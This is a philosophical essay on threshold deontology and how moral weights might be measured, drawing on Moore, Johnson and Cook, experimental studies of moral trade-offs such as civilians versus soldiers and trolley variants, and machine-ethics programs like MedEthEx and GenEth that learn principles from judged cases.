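### Reasons for having a threshold

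Moore thinks the prohibition wins in ordinary cases because it is more *stringent* than the obligation to bring about good results, meaning that it has a stronger claim on us. As the stakes rise, the obligation to prevent the disaster can become the more stringent of the two. This is his answer to the charge that thresholds are ad hoc, since the same comparison settles cases on both sides of the threshold.

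This is a good answer to Alexander's complaint about motives, but we can't use it to set a threshold until we know how to measure stringency. Moore recognises that the measure must not beg the question. If we call the norm against torture more stringent than the obligation to save 99 people only because we have already put the threshold at 100, we haven't explained why the threshold is 100.

Johnson tries to derive thresholds from respect for persons, which deontologists usually invoke to defend prohibitions. Respect forbids Janik to treat the bystander in certain ways. She argues that it also requires him to *acknowledge* everyone else his choice affects, by giving them a real place in his deliberation. On an absolutist view, nothing about the people in the cities could change Janik's decision once he sees that saving them means killing the bystander, so Johnson thinks it would be insincere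 to say he had taken them into account. If they must be able to change his decision, there must be some point at which he may kill.

Johnson argues that Leona must not kill one patient to save five, because actively harming someone shows much greater disrespect than allowing harm, so an agent must allow a great deal of harm before she considers killing. The bystander's claim also still holds past the threshold. Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls *tragic remorse*, a mixture of guilt and anguish about an act he knows was necessary. By contrast, a rich woman who saves 10,000 lives by giving away a million dollars has nothing to feel remorse about. Johnson uses this difference to answer Alexander's complaint that past the threshold people become expendable resources.

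If Johnson's argument works, it gives a deontologist an independent reason to have a threshold and to put it well above one life. But an absolutist can resist the argument. She would agree that Janik would have to make a phone call if it would save the cities, and so that the people in them can change what he ought to do. She denies the stronger claim Johnson needs, which is that they must be able to change it even when saving them requires killing someone.

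The argument also doesn't determine the threshold, since 1,000 and a billion would both satisfy it. Johnson admits this. She doubts that any foundational theory will settle where the threshold lies, and she leaves the question to reflective equilibrium.

### Asking people

Cook does offer a way to find the number. He first replaces the single threshold with a range. For example, murder might be forbidden up to Act 49, optional from Act 50 to Act 100, and required after that. Separate justifying and requiring weights can produce the same pattern. He would then find the ends of the range by asking people about many cases. The range begins where their intuitions, on average, become unclear and ends where they become clear again.

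Cook agrees with Ellis that killing and saving lives have no common scale. But he thinks averaging intuitions is not arbitrary, because moderate deontology aims to give structure to common-sense morality, which gives weight to both. He gives no detailed method and cites no surveys, though psychologists have run experiments on such trade-offs.

The threshold depends heavily on which average is used. Suppose five people would permit killing one person to save at least 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 people respectively. The median is 100, but the mean is 200,232. If an absolutist joins the group, there is no finite mean, while the median rises only to 550. Cook would leave out absolutists, along with people who think we should always do whatever has the best results, because both reject common sense. But a builder who excludes people for their intuitions has partly chosen the answer before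 collecting the data.

It's also doubtful that unclear intuitions show an act is optional. Someone who doesn't know whether Act 60 is right may think it is either forbidden or required, but not know which. Similarly, a doctor's uncertainty about whether a drug is safe doesn't show that prescribing it is optional.

Even a perfect survey would not satisfy Alexander and Ellis. Cook quotes a later remark by Alexander that if almost everyone's intuition favoured 56, he would still want to know why that should settle the matter. Ellis says that universal agreement on 50, with no reason behind it, would be "an utterly bizarre mystery". Cook replies that a theory of common-sense morality can take people's intuitions for granted. That is reasonable for a descriptive model, but in a normative model, intuitions supply a number without an independent reason for it. If we set the threshold at 56 because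 people say 56, we can't cite their agreement as evidence that the model is right.

Cook goes further and suggests that the group's values determine the correct threshold, so different cultures could have different ones. He allows that people can reflect and change their minds. But suppose a reformer thinks her society is too ready to torture, and most people disagree. On Cook's view, she is wrong about where the threshold lies until enough of them agree with her, even if her arguments are good.

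### Thresholds with a purpose

Ellis wants to keep the middle ground too, but he would give up the idea that acts like murder are wrong simply because of what they are. He suggests that we treat moral requirements like laws, which have aims. A legislature that had to say when killing was permissible could use the law's aim to find a reasonable range, then choose an arbitrary point within it, as legislatures do when they set speed limits.

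He only sketches this proposal, but it could support a particular threshold without relying on intuitions about the cases. Suppose the aim is to protect people's lives, and officials who say they must kill someone to save fifty are right only one time in ten. Each killing would then save five people on average, so the legislature would have a reason to raise the threshold. If officials became more reliable, the legislature could lower the threshold again.

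Most deontologists would find this hard to accept, because it would make the norm against killing Leona's patient depend on the aim of the rules and on facts about how people apply them. Most deontologists think killing him would be wrong even if surgeons never made mistakes.

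## Do people trade moral norms off, or treat some as absolute?

Cook wanted to locate the threshold by asking people about many cases, but most experiments on such conflicts have used only one or two versions of the trolley problem. In the footbridge version, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you push a large man off a bridge into its path. Researchers can learn little about weights from a person's refusal to push him, because the person may think the norm against killing is absolute or only that it outweighs saving five lives. And since people can only choose to push or not to push, they can't give an answer that partly satisfies both sides.

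### Civilians and soldiers

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) presents a dilemma that includes compromises between two extremes. Country A is certain to win a long war against country B and has to decide how to end it. If A uses only conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die but almost no civilians. If A's bombs kill 4 million of B's civilians, B will surrender at once and almost all the soldiers will live. A can also kill 1, 2 or 3 million civilians, in which case 5, 3 or 2 million soldiers will die, respectively. Participants chose the option that felt morally right.

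The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online and gave each of them 21 scenarios of this kind. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Fifteen scenarios had in-between options. Everyone went through the full set twice, once in each of two framings. In the baseline framing, the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. In the other framing, 845 participants read that the civilians had supported the war, and 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered.

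Seventy-one percent of participants chose an in-between option in at least one framing. Few of these choices look accidental, because 85% of the people who compromised in a given framing did so at least three times. Participants also saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers.

The 71% can't have been following an absolute norm against killing civilians, because every in-between option kills at least a million of them. But compromises could also come from confusion, so Guzmán and colleagues tested whether each person's answers were consistent, using the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* from economics. Suppose 6 million soldiers and 3 million civilians are at risk, and you choose to kill all the civilians, though you could have spared a million of them by sacrificing 2 million soldiers. In the next scenario, 7 million soldiers and 2 million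 civilians are at risk, and you spare a million civilians by sacrificing 4 million soldiers. You have refused to sacrifice 2 million soldiers for a million civilians, then agreed to sacrifice 4 million. If saving more people always counts as better, no single ranking of outcomes can produce both answers.

Across 21 scenarios, a person could violate this standard up to 152 times. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. In a tougher benchmark, each simulated person combined answers from many different participants, so the answers varied with the numbers as real ones did on average. These simulated people still had a median of 45 violations, while the real participants had a median of 0.

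In the baseline framing, 71% of participants made no violations. Some of them spared every civilian every time, which is automatically consistent. But 59% of the compromisers also made no violations, and 92% made seven or fewer. The compromisers did better than simulated people who were perfectly consistent except for one random slip, of whom 39% made no violations and 76% made seven or fewer.

### What the fitted weights mean

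Guzmán and colleagues then fitted a formula to the average answers. It has a weight *w* for civilians, which leaves 1 − *w* for soldiers, and a setting for how strongly choices respond to the number of soldiers that each civilian death saves. That setting came out between 1.88 and 1.99. If we round it to 2, the formula becomes

rightness = √(*w* × civilians spared) + √((1 − *w*) × soldiers saved).

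We multiply the number of survivors in each group by the group's weight, take the square root of each result and add the roots. The best option has the highest total. Because of the square roots, the first million survivors in a group add more to the total than the last million, so the formula favours saving some of each group over saving all of one.

The estimated weight on civilians depended on the framing. The last two columns of the table show the results of the rounded formula for the scenario with 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers at risk.

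| Framing | Weight on civilians | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |

These shifts make moral sense, since it seems fairer for harm to fall on people who chose the war. Individuals mostly shifted in the same direction. Across all 21 scenarios, 69% of participants never spared more civilians because the civilians had supported the war, or more soldiers because the soldiers had volunteered. The weight participants gave a life varied with the case, as a holist like Tucker would expect.

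The result is harder to reconcile with a model that gives every life a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Such a model allows a compromise only when the totals tie. With weights of 0.61 for a civilian and 0.39 for a soldier, it implies sparing every civilian if each civilian death would save fewer than about 1.56 soldiers, and sparing none if it would save more. Most participants didn't answer this way.

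The number of soldiers one civilian is worth therefore depends on how many of each are already safe, so a weight of 0.80 doesn't fix it at four. Under the rounded formula, one civilian is worth two soldiers if equal numbers of each are already safe, and four soldiers if four times as many soldiers as civilians are safe. A builder who copied the weights 0.80 and 0.20 into a model that simply adds up lives would get the wrong exchange rate.

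The weights are also averages across participants, including those who never compromised. If half the participants spared every civilian and the other half spared none, the average would look like a compromise that nobody had chosen. The consistency test avoids this problem because it uses each person's choices separately, but it doesn't yield individual weights.

### Greene's objection

Joshua Greene's *dual-process theory* explains trolley verdicts by two mental processes that can conflict. An alarm-like emotion makes harming the man on the bridge feel forbidden, while slower reasoning about the number of lives saved favours pushing him. Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested that the mind treats this alarm as one of its "absolute demands, rather than fungible preferences", so nothing can be weighed against it. They said this was speculative and called for a test. Guzmán and colleagues took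 this suggestion to predict that people would kill all the civilians or none, apart from occasional mistakes.

Greene replied, in the title of his letter, that his theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) respond that he missed their main point, that the compromises were consistent. They add that the paper he cites, on how the brain integrates emotion with a count of lives, doesn't address compromises, so it can't be used to work out how many civilians people would think it right to kill. They conclude that no version of the theory can explain the results.

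This is a good reply to the versions of the theory Greene had published. But he could add a step that weighs the emotion against the lives saved. His theory would then predict consistent compromises too, though it would also be much closer to theirs. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a commentary on a different paper, Greene accepts that the theory "needs revision", but maintains that studies of brain damage support separate emotional and rational responses. That is compatible with trade-offs, since people could weigh the two responses against each other.

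Guzmán and colleagues also argue that the weighing must be unconscious, because someone who reasoned her way to consistency would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. This doesn't seem to follow, because a simple conscious rule can also produce consistent answers. Someone who decided to spare half the civilians and save half the soldiers each time would be consistent apart from rounding, without having to remember any earlier answers, because her choices would always maximise the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. This rule can't explain the average answers, however, which changed with the number of soldiers saved per civilian.

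### People who refuse to trade

Of the participants, 367 (21%) never compromised. In both framings, each of them always chose the same extreme, either sparing every civilian or minimising total deaths, so at most 21% of the sample always spared every civilian.

Guzmán and colleagues' model can represent these people by giving soldiers a weight of zero. An absolute norm against killing civilians predicts the same answers, and so does a finite weight. No scenario saved more than 7 soldiers per civilian killed, so someone who valued one civilian as much as nine soldiers and added up the values would also have spared every civilian. A scenario that saved more than nine soldiers per civilian would have distinguished this person from an absolutist, but, as we saw earlier, no finite list of cases can rule out every finite weight.

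In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca instead asked people directly whether they would ever make the trade. A *protected value* is one that a person refuses to trade off against other values, especially money. They found that people who refused such trades also tended to treat the amount of damage as irrelevant, so that a small breach was as bad as a large one, to see the obligation as tied to their own participation, and to get angry at the thought of the trade.

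This refusal is better evidence of absolute norms than any list of verdicts, because it covers every amount. Taken literally, the indifference to quantity also suggests that people's absolute norms work like infinite weights rather than lexical priority, under which the number of breaches matters.

But we probably shouldn't take such refusals literally. Someone who says that no benefit could justify destroying a forest is probably thinking of timber profits, not a cure for cancer. Asking the same people both kinds of question would help. If someone says that nothing could justify bombing civilians and then chooses an option that kills a million of them, she has either changed her mind or didn't mean her first answer literally.

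### How many lives are enough?

In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing choice but varied the numbers. In one version of their scenario, Harry can save two people from a terrorist attack, but his plan requires the death of a bystander, Robert. Other participants read versions in which the plan would kill one person to save 100, or kill 99 to save 100. Each participant rated whether Harry should go ahead, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should).

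Most people were confident that Harry should not kill 99 to save 100, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100. They were about evenly split on killing one to save two. In a follow-up, average ratings were nearly identical whether the plan would kill one to save two, 10 to save 20 or 100 to save 200. This supports the idea that people require a fixed ratio of lives saved to lives lost rather than a fixed surplus, since the surplus rose from 1 to 100 across these cases. Nelkin and colleagues think people may also be right to use the ratio, because killing 100 to save 200 looks equivalent to killing one to save two a hundred times.

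They read these results as support for threshold deontology. Someone who always minimises deaths would kill 99 to save 100, and an absolutist would not kill one to save 100. Neither group changes its answer with the ratio, so a mixture of the two wouldn't explain the results either. At least some people must have a threshold, apparently far lower than the catastrophes philosophers such as Moore usually have in mind.

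But plain weighing fits the results equally well, because a model can produce a two-to-one ratio just by giving killing someone oneself twice the weight of saving a life. Nelkin and colleagues reject a related explanation, that people simply want to minimise the number of killings, whoever commits them. The terrorists would kill the two people Harry could save, so a person with that aim would always approve of killing one to save two. Their argument works against this explanation, but it doesn't rule out a model that gives extra weight to a person's own killings.

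We also can't tell from this design where any individual's threshold is. Each participant answered for only one ratio, so the even split at one to two might mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the participants had thresholds below two and half above it.

The threshold also depends on how the story is told. Participants who read about Bob, who could destroy a missile with a rocket that would kill bystanders, generally favoured killing four people to save five, a ratio of only 1.25. Those who read about Harry's unspecified plan were split at a ratio of 2. Nelkin and colleagues explain the difference by saying that Bob's story is more concrete and that people are generally more willing to act in concrete cases. If so, a model calibrated on one kind of story will mispredict verdicts about the other.

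### Weights and risk

Huemer proposed that an action with probability *p* of breaching a norm should count for *p* times the weight of an action that is sure to breach it. Participants' ratings in Nelkin and colleagues' study partly fit this proposal. The ratings were about the same whether a rocket was certain to kill one person or had a 1% chance of killing 100. But participants didn't treat the chance of saving people in the same way. They favoured killing four people to save five for certain, and opposed killing four for a 1% chance of saving 500, though both plans save five people on average.

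Participants' judgments also depended on how much danger the bystanders were already in. Participants were confident that Harry should raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0% to 25% in order to save two people. They were also confident that he should not raise it from 75% to 100% to save two people, even though both actions add one expected death.

When participants had to choose between raising the risk from 0% to 95% and raising it from 95% to 100%, they showed no significant preference. The larger increase adds 3.8 expected deaths and the smaller one adds 0.2, so people were willing to accept 19 times as much expected harm to avoid making a death certain. A model that simply multiplies a weight on killing by the added risk cannot explain this, whatever the weight. Nelkin and colleagues suggest that people may have an especially strong right against having their death made certain,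 but they admit that deontologists have not explained why.

### Separating norms from consequences

The *CNI model*, which Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the best-known attempt to measure the influence of norms and consequences separately. It addresses a weakness of the footbridge case, where someone who doesn't push may be following a norm or may prefer to do nothing. The model's three parameters are probabilities. With probability C, a person chooses the option with the better consequences. If consequences don't decide her choice, she follows the norm with probability N. If the norm doesn't decide it either, she chooses inaction with probability I and action otherwise.

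To estimate the parameters, researchers use four versions of each dilemma. In one set, you are a surgeon deciding either whether to kill a patient for his organs or whether to stop another surgeon from doing so. In each case, the organs would either save several lives or bring only a minor benefit. If C is 0.3, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6, a person answers by consequences 30% of the time and by the norm 35% of the time (half of the remaining 70%). In the last 35% of cases she falls back on her bias, which leads her to act in 40% of them, or 14% of all cases.

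| What you could do | Organs would | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the patient | save several lives | acting | not acting | 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44 |
| Kill the patient | bring a minor benefit | not acting | not acting | 0.14 |
| Stop the other surgeon | save several lives | not acting | acting | 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.49 |
| Stop the other surgeon | bring a minor benefit | acting | acting | 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.79 |

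We can recover C by comparing rows that differ only in consequences. Both 0.44 − 0.14 and 0.79 − 0.49 give 0.30. A similar comparison between killing the patient and stopping the other surgeon gives N.

C and N are not weights in the sense used so far. An N of 0.5 means that the norm determines half of the answers that consequences don't settle. It doesn't measure how many lives would outweigh the norm. Finding that out would require varying the number of lives, as Nelkin and colleagues did. The model also doesn't include any weighing of consequences against norms, because whenever consequences affect an answer, they settle it.

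Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that a preference for inaction can't be separated from norms in this way, because many deontological norms, such as "first, do no harm", are norms against acting. Baron and Ilana Ritov had earlier found that many people oppose a vaccine whose side effects would kill half as many people as the disease it prevents. The CNI model could attribute this to a bias towards inaction that has nothing to do with morality. Baron and Goodwin think the bias is itself deontological and explains why these people reject the option with the better consequences.

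Baron and Goodwin also argue that the four versions don't hold the norm constant. The norm against killing a patient yourself is much stronger than the norm that requires you to stop a colleague from killing one. If people intervene against a colleague less often than the model's norm parameter implies, the model may show a bias towards inaction when they are really responding to a weaker norm. Participants may also disagree with the researchers about which consequences are worse or what the norm requires. Baron and Goodwin asked participants to judge both, and conclude that such disagreements explain much of what the CNI studies found.

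The objection about unequal norms seems decisive against using a single N for both kinds of case. The objection about inaction seems less decisive, because someone who preferred inaction even when no harm was at stake would hardly be following "do no harm". But researchers would have to match the strength of the norms before they could identify such a preference, and Baron and Goodwin knew of no study that had done so.

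### Letting people decline to decide

Later evidence supports part of this critique. In 2024, Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and Karl Christoph Klauer let participants skip a dilemma when they were uncertain, and added a parameter S for skipping. With these extra answers, they could estimate N separately for norms that forbid an act and norms that require one, and C separately for each of the four versions. This *CNIS model* described the data better than one with a single N and a single C, even after accounting for its extra parameters (*Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026).

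The result makes sense for consequences too. Some versions put five lives at stake and others only mild discomfort, so we would expect how often consequences determine people's answers to differ between them. But it means C and N depend partly on the dilemmas, so researchers can't treat them as fixed traits of a person.

The CNIS model still can't represent someone who feels torn, because consequences decide the response whenever they have any influence. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer therefore propose a *Conflict model* for dilemmas in which the norm and the consequences favour different options. A person detects the conflict with some probability, then either resolves it or skips the dilemma. If she resolves it, she follows the consequences with probability C/(C + N), which is 37.5% when C is 0.3 and N is 0.5. This is closer to weighing than the CNI model is, but the stronger side is only more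 likely to win, whereas on Ross's view the weightier duty should win every time.

They tested the model in three experiments, always with one life against five when lives were at stake on both sides. In the main analysis of the first experiment, 787 people judged 24 dilemmas over two sessions. Half the dilemmas involved killing as a means and half involved killing as a foreseen side effect. Participants also read answers from two fictional people who disagreed and criticised each other, and decided whose work to approve. The researchers sorted them into four groups:

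- 54.1% sided with the person who rejected the sacrifice in both kinds of dilemma.
- 21.7% sided with the person who accepted it in both.
- 10.4% rejected killing as a means but accepted it as a side effect, in line with the doctrine of double effect.
- 13.7% had no clear leaning on sacrifice, but thought that people were obliged to make sacrifices of their own to help strangers.

The largest group refused to kill one person to save five, but this doesn't show that they were absolutists, because someone who would kill one only to save at least six, or a million, would also refuse. People's verdicts also didn't always match the principles they endorsed. All four groups answered differently when the killing was a means than when it was a side effect, though only the double-effect group had endorsed that distinction. The wording may explain some of this, because the victim "will die" when killing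 is the means but "will highly likely die" when it is a side effect.

The Conflict model predicted answers better than the CNIS model with the same number of parameters (14). The comparison estimated how well each model would predict answers it had not been fitted to, so flexibility alone does not explain the Conflict model's advantage.

The second experiment, with 1,013 people, tested what the conflict parameter measures. Participants rated how torn they felt on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings were about two points higher when norms and consequences conflicted. People whose ratings increased more tended to have a higher conflict parameter, although the correlation was modest (0.34 in one group and 0.13 in the other).

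One group read in the instructions that at most 10% of responses to a typical difficult scenario are skips, and that answering is better than skipping. The other read that at least 25% are skips, and that skipping is better than answering mistakenly. When norms and consequences conflicted, the estimated skipping rate was 2% in the first group and 13% in the second. A skip is therefore good evidence that someone is torn, but the number of skips depends heavily on how acceptable people think skipping is.

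In the third experiment, 605 people judged dilemmas either with or without the option to skip. Without that option, people who chose to act in a conflict were about as likely to feel mostly torn as mostly confident. Those who chose to act when they could skip were more often confident, which suggests that the usual format makes some people give verdicts they don't really hold. The CNI model failed to reproduce even the average answers in the format it was designed for. The Conflict model reproduced the averages when skipping was possible, but not how much people varied. It had 14 parameters to match 16 response rates, so its success with the averages is weaker evidence than its predictions in the earlier experiments.

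A skip option could also help with Cook's proposal, since he wanted to know where people's intuitions become unclear. Researchers would need to offer it across a wide range of numbers, not only in cases of one life against five.

### Judging two cases together

In most of these studies, participants judge one case at a time, and they may answer differently when they compare cases. Nelkin and colleagues told some participants about a rocket that would certainly kill one bystander while saving two people, and others about a rocket that had a 25% chance of killing four bystanders while saving two. The two groups' average ratings were nearly identical. But participants who saw both rockets and had to choose preferred the one that spread the risk over four bystanders.

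Nelkin and colleagues don't think these answers conflict. When there is only one rocket, the alternative is to do nothing, and someone can approve of each rocket over doing nothing while still preferring one rocket to the other. They are right, and the weighing procedure works the same way. On this reading, a model needs both verdicts on separate cases and comparisons between options, because ratings of separate cases would not have revealed the preference for spreading risk.

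In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right* (2018), Netta Barak-Corren and colleagues tested people on the footbridge case and on the version in which you can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. People who see these cases separately usually approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man. Considering the two cases together changed people's verdicts and made them more consistent. If someone changes her mind about the footbridge only because she has also read about the side track, her options on the bridge are still the same. Her verdict must then depend partly on the comparison, and so will any weight that a model builder infers from her verdict.

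A descriptive model can handle this by specifying how people see the cases. The builder of a normative model has to decide which verdict is better evidence. Comparing the cases may help people notice that the same number of lives is at stake in both, but it may also lead them to overlook a real difference between diverting a trolley and using a man's body to stop it. More consistent verdicts are easier to fit with a single set of weights, but that doesn't make them more likely to be correct.

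## Can a program learn the weights from judged cases?

A person who fits a model to verdicts by hand can easily choose settings to get particular answers. A computer can do the fitting instead. Someone describes each case by the norms at stake and attaches a verdict from experts or the public. A program then searches for settings that reproduce those verdicts and applies them to new cases. If the results match the same judges' verdicts on the new cases, the settings do more than reproduce the decisions they were fitted to.

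### Four verdicts about refusing treatment

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, described MedEthEx, an early program of this kind. They accepted Ross's idea of competing duties, but thought that leaving conflicts to intuition would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. MedEthEx deals with one sort of conflict, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

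Three duties are at stake: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous, which means the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure, pain, irrational fear and the like. Otherwise accepting scores +1. The harm at stake and the loss of benefit can each be none, some or severe, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The program learned from four of them.

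| The patient refuses | Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | Fully autonomous? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | 2 | 2 | Yes | Accept |
| medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0 | 1 | No | Accept |
| chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | 1 | 1 | No | Try again |
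| simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | 0 | 2 | No | Try again |

In the antibiotic case, trying again scores +2 on harm, +2 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while accepting scores −2, −2 and +2. Accepting is therefore 4 points behind on both harm and benefit and 3 points ahead on autonomy, but the ethicists still prefer it.

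MedEthEx used *inductive logic programming*, a method that searches for general rules covering every correct answer in the training set and none of the incorrect ones. It found four clauses. One option is preferable to the other if it meets any of these conditions:

1. It is at least 3 ahead on autonomy.
2. It is at most 1 behind on harm, 3 behind on benefit and 1 behind on autonomy.
3. It is at least 1 ahead on harm and at most 2 behind on autonomy.
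4. It is at least 3 ahead on benefit and at most 2 behind on autonomy.

In words, the worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit.

These clauses contain no weights. Anderson and colleagues thought that a fixed weight for each duty could not express how the duties interact. Their own cases support this, because no positive weights fit both the antibiotic and the chemotherapy verdicts. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. The antibiotic verdict requires 4*h* + 4*b* < 3*a*, so *h* + *b* must be less than three-quarters of *a*. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *h* + *b* must be more than *a*.

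However, the difficulty comes from the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, the weights 5, 3 and 4 would give the same verdicts as the four clauses in all 18 combinations. The verdicts therefore do not favour either representation.

Anderson and colleagues report that the principle also covered the 14 combinations outside the training set. The four training verdicts already imply 12 of these, provided that scoring better on a duty never makes an option worse, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. For example, if the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should accept every fully autonomous refusal with less at stake. In the other two combinations, the refusal is not fully autonomous and would cause some or severe harm but no loss of benefit. The program answered that the worker should try again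 in both, because its search favoured clauses that restrict as few duties as possible.

That preference for short clauses affects a philosophical conclusion. Anderson and colleagues say the principle supports Ross's view that harm counts for more than benefit. But a rule that gives the two equal weight fits the four training verdicts equally well. Under that rule, the worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous whenever the harm and benefit at stake add up to at least 2. The two rules differ on only one combination, in which the patient would suffer some harm and lose no benefit. The support for Ross depends on that combination, where Anderson and colleagues also count challenging the refusal as correct.

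The first clause looks like an absolute norm, since it ignores harm and benefit. A single verdict was enough to produce it because the antibiotic case is at the top of both scales. But those scales measure only harm and benefit to the patient. If his infection were contagious, the scores would not change, so the program would give the same answer however many of his neighbours were at risk.

### Letting the ethicist add duties

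MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. Its successor, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), builds the list in dialogue with an ethicist. She enters a case, says which option is better and names the features that matter. If two cases have the same description but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and she has to add a feature or use a finer scale.

Their example is a car that can take over from its driver. It should not take over from a driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, but it should from one who is far above the speed limit for no good reason. If the ethicist described both cases only as speeding, her verdicts would contradict each other. She could then add the imminent harm to the passenger, or record that the second driver is much further over the limit. Ross's follower, who sets the weights afresh in each case, also had to find a relevant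 difference. But this repair assumes that both verdicts are correct. If one is a mistake, the ethicist will add a distinction that doesn't matter.

Anderson and Anderson describe six driving cases and give the principle that GenEth derived from the first four. One option is preferable to another if it scores at least 1 point higher on staying in lane or on preventing a collision. It is also preferable if it scores no more than 1 point lower on staying in lane, no more than 1 point lower on respecting the driver's autonomy and no more than 3 points lower on preventing imminent harm.

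In the sixth case, somebody is in front of the car and the driver hasn't begun to brake. Leaving him in control scores 2 higher on autonomy, the same on staying in lane and only 2 lower on preventing harm. The principle therefore implies that the car should not intervene, but the ethicists judged that it should take over. The principle also gives the wrong answer in the fifth case, where the driver is speeding for no good reason.

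GenEth would revise the principle once it had these cases, and Anderson and Anderson call its answers about untested cases provisional. But the example is still a warning about small training sets. Four verdicts nearly settled MedEthEx's 18 combinations because there were few possibilities and the antibiotic case was extreme. With five duties and wider scales, four verdicts did not rule out a principle under which a car would run people over.

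### Breeding better weights

Alcaraz and colleagues, whose weighing model includes reasons that other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel, do estimate numerical weights. The builder first has to specify which considerations matter and how they bear on the options and on each other. The program then looks for the numbers with a *genetic algorithm*, a search that imitates natural selection:

1. Start with 10 candidates. Each is a complete list of weights, and every weight is initially 2.5.
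2. Score each candidate by the number of training cases in which it permits exactly the right options.
3. Keep the candidates with high scores, and replace the rest by combining pairs of candidates.
4. In each new candidate, change one weight to a random number between 0 and 5.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a candidate gets every case right or 100 rounds have passed.

The cabin case shows how combining candidates can help. Suppose one candidate gives the hiker's life a weight of 4, the owner's property 3 and avoiding a chill 3.5. It correctly permits her to burn the furniture to survive, but it also permits her to burn it to avoid a chill. Another candidate gives them weights of 1, 2 and 0.5, so it correctly forbids burning the furniture to avoid a chill, but it also forbids burning it to survive. A new candidate that takes its first two weights from the first candidate and its third from the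 second has weights of 4, 3 and 0.5, and gets both verdicts right.

The search would stop there, even though many other weights fit the same verdicts, because the algorithm returns the first weights it finds that fit.

To test the method, Alcaraz and colleagues generated random networks of considerations with hidden weights and used them to calculate the verdicts in 500 cases, each with five options. The program learned from 200 cases and predicted the other 300. It got about 90% of the new cases right with 50 considerations and more than 80% with 100. The table shows the results for 50 considerations under each of their four rules for modifying weights. In the third column, each training verdict had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one. The last column shows the results without learning, with every weight left at 2.5.

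| Rule | Learned weights | Learned from 40% noise | All weights equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3% | 90.6% | 62.0% |
| Multiplicative | 92.1% | 92.6% | 69.1% |
| First mixed rule | 94.7% | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Second mixed rule | 94.6% | 94.2% | 72.5% |

Equal weights do surprisingly well because knowing which considerations favour which option is often enough. Alcaraz and colleagues say that good estimates of the weights add 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, but the gain in these figures is only 22 to 28 points. Much of the program's success therefore comes from the structure of the cases, which in practice experts would have to supply.

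They take the results with noise as a sign that the method can cope with real data. It can probably cope with careless mistakes, since random errors tend to cancel out. But experts' errors may all go in the same direction. If every ethicist on a panel gives too little weight to religious convictions, the program will learn to do the same, and it will still score well on new cases judged by the same panel.

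The experiments also don't show whether people's verdicts come from weighted reasons, because the artificial verdicts were designed to come from them. Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the framework on real-world data and that it is not ready for practical use. One clear advantage of GenEth over this framework is that an ethicist can read the principle it learns and object to it. But GenEth can't learn from inconsistent verdicts until somebody removes the inconsistencies.

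### What choices between pairs leave out

Researchers who want to learn the public's weights often ask people to choose between two options, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Flanigan and Si prove that some values cannot be detected from such choices, no matter how many choices people make.

Here is a version of their example. A charity has two equal grants to give, and the candidates for both are your cousin Ann and a stranger, Bob. You give a weight of 0.99 to equality, meaning that each of them gets one grant, and 0.01 to helping your family. A researcher asks who should get the first grant. Equality favours Ann if Bob will get the second grant, and favours Bob by the same amount if Ann will get it. The researcher doesn't mention the second grant, so equality favours neither of them, and you choose Ann because of your slight preference for family. The same happens when the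 researcher asks about the second grant.

You have chosen Ann twice. A program that treats each choice as independent will infer that you care only about family, and it will give her both grants. By your weights, that outcome scores 0.01, while an equal split scores 0.995. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because a weight on equality of 0, 0.5 or 0.99 would produce the same preferences, apart from differences in how noisy the answers are.

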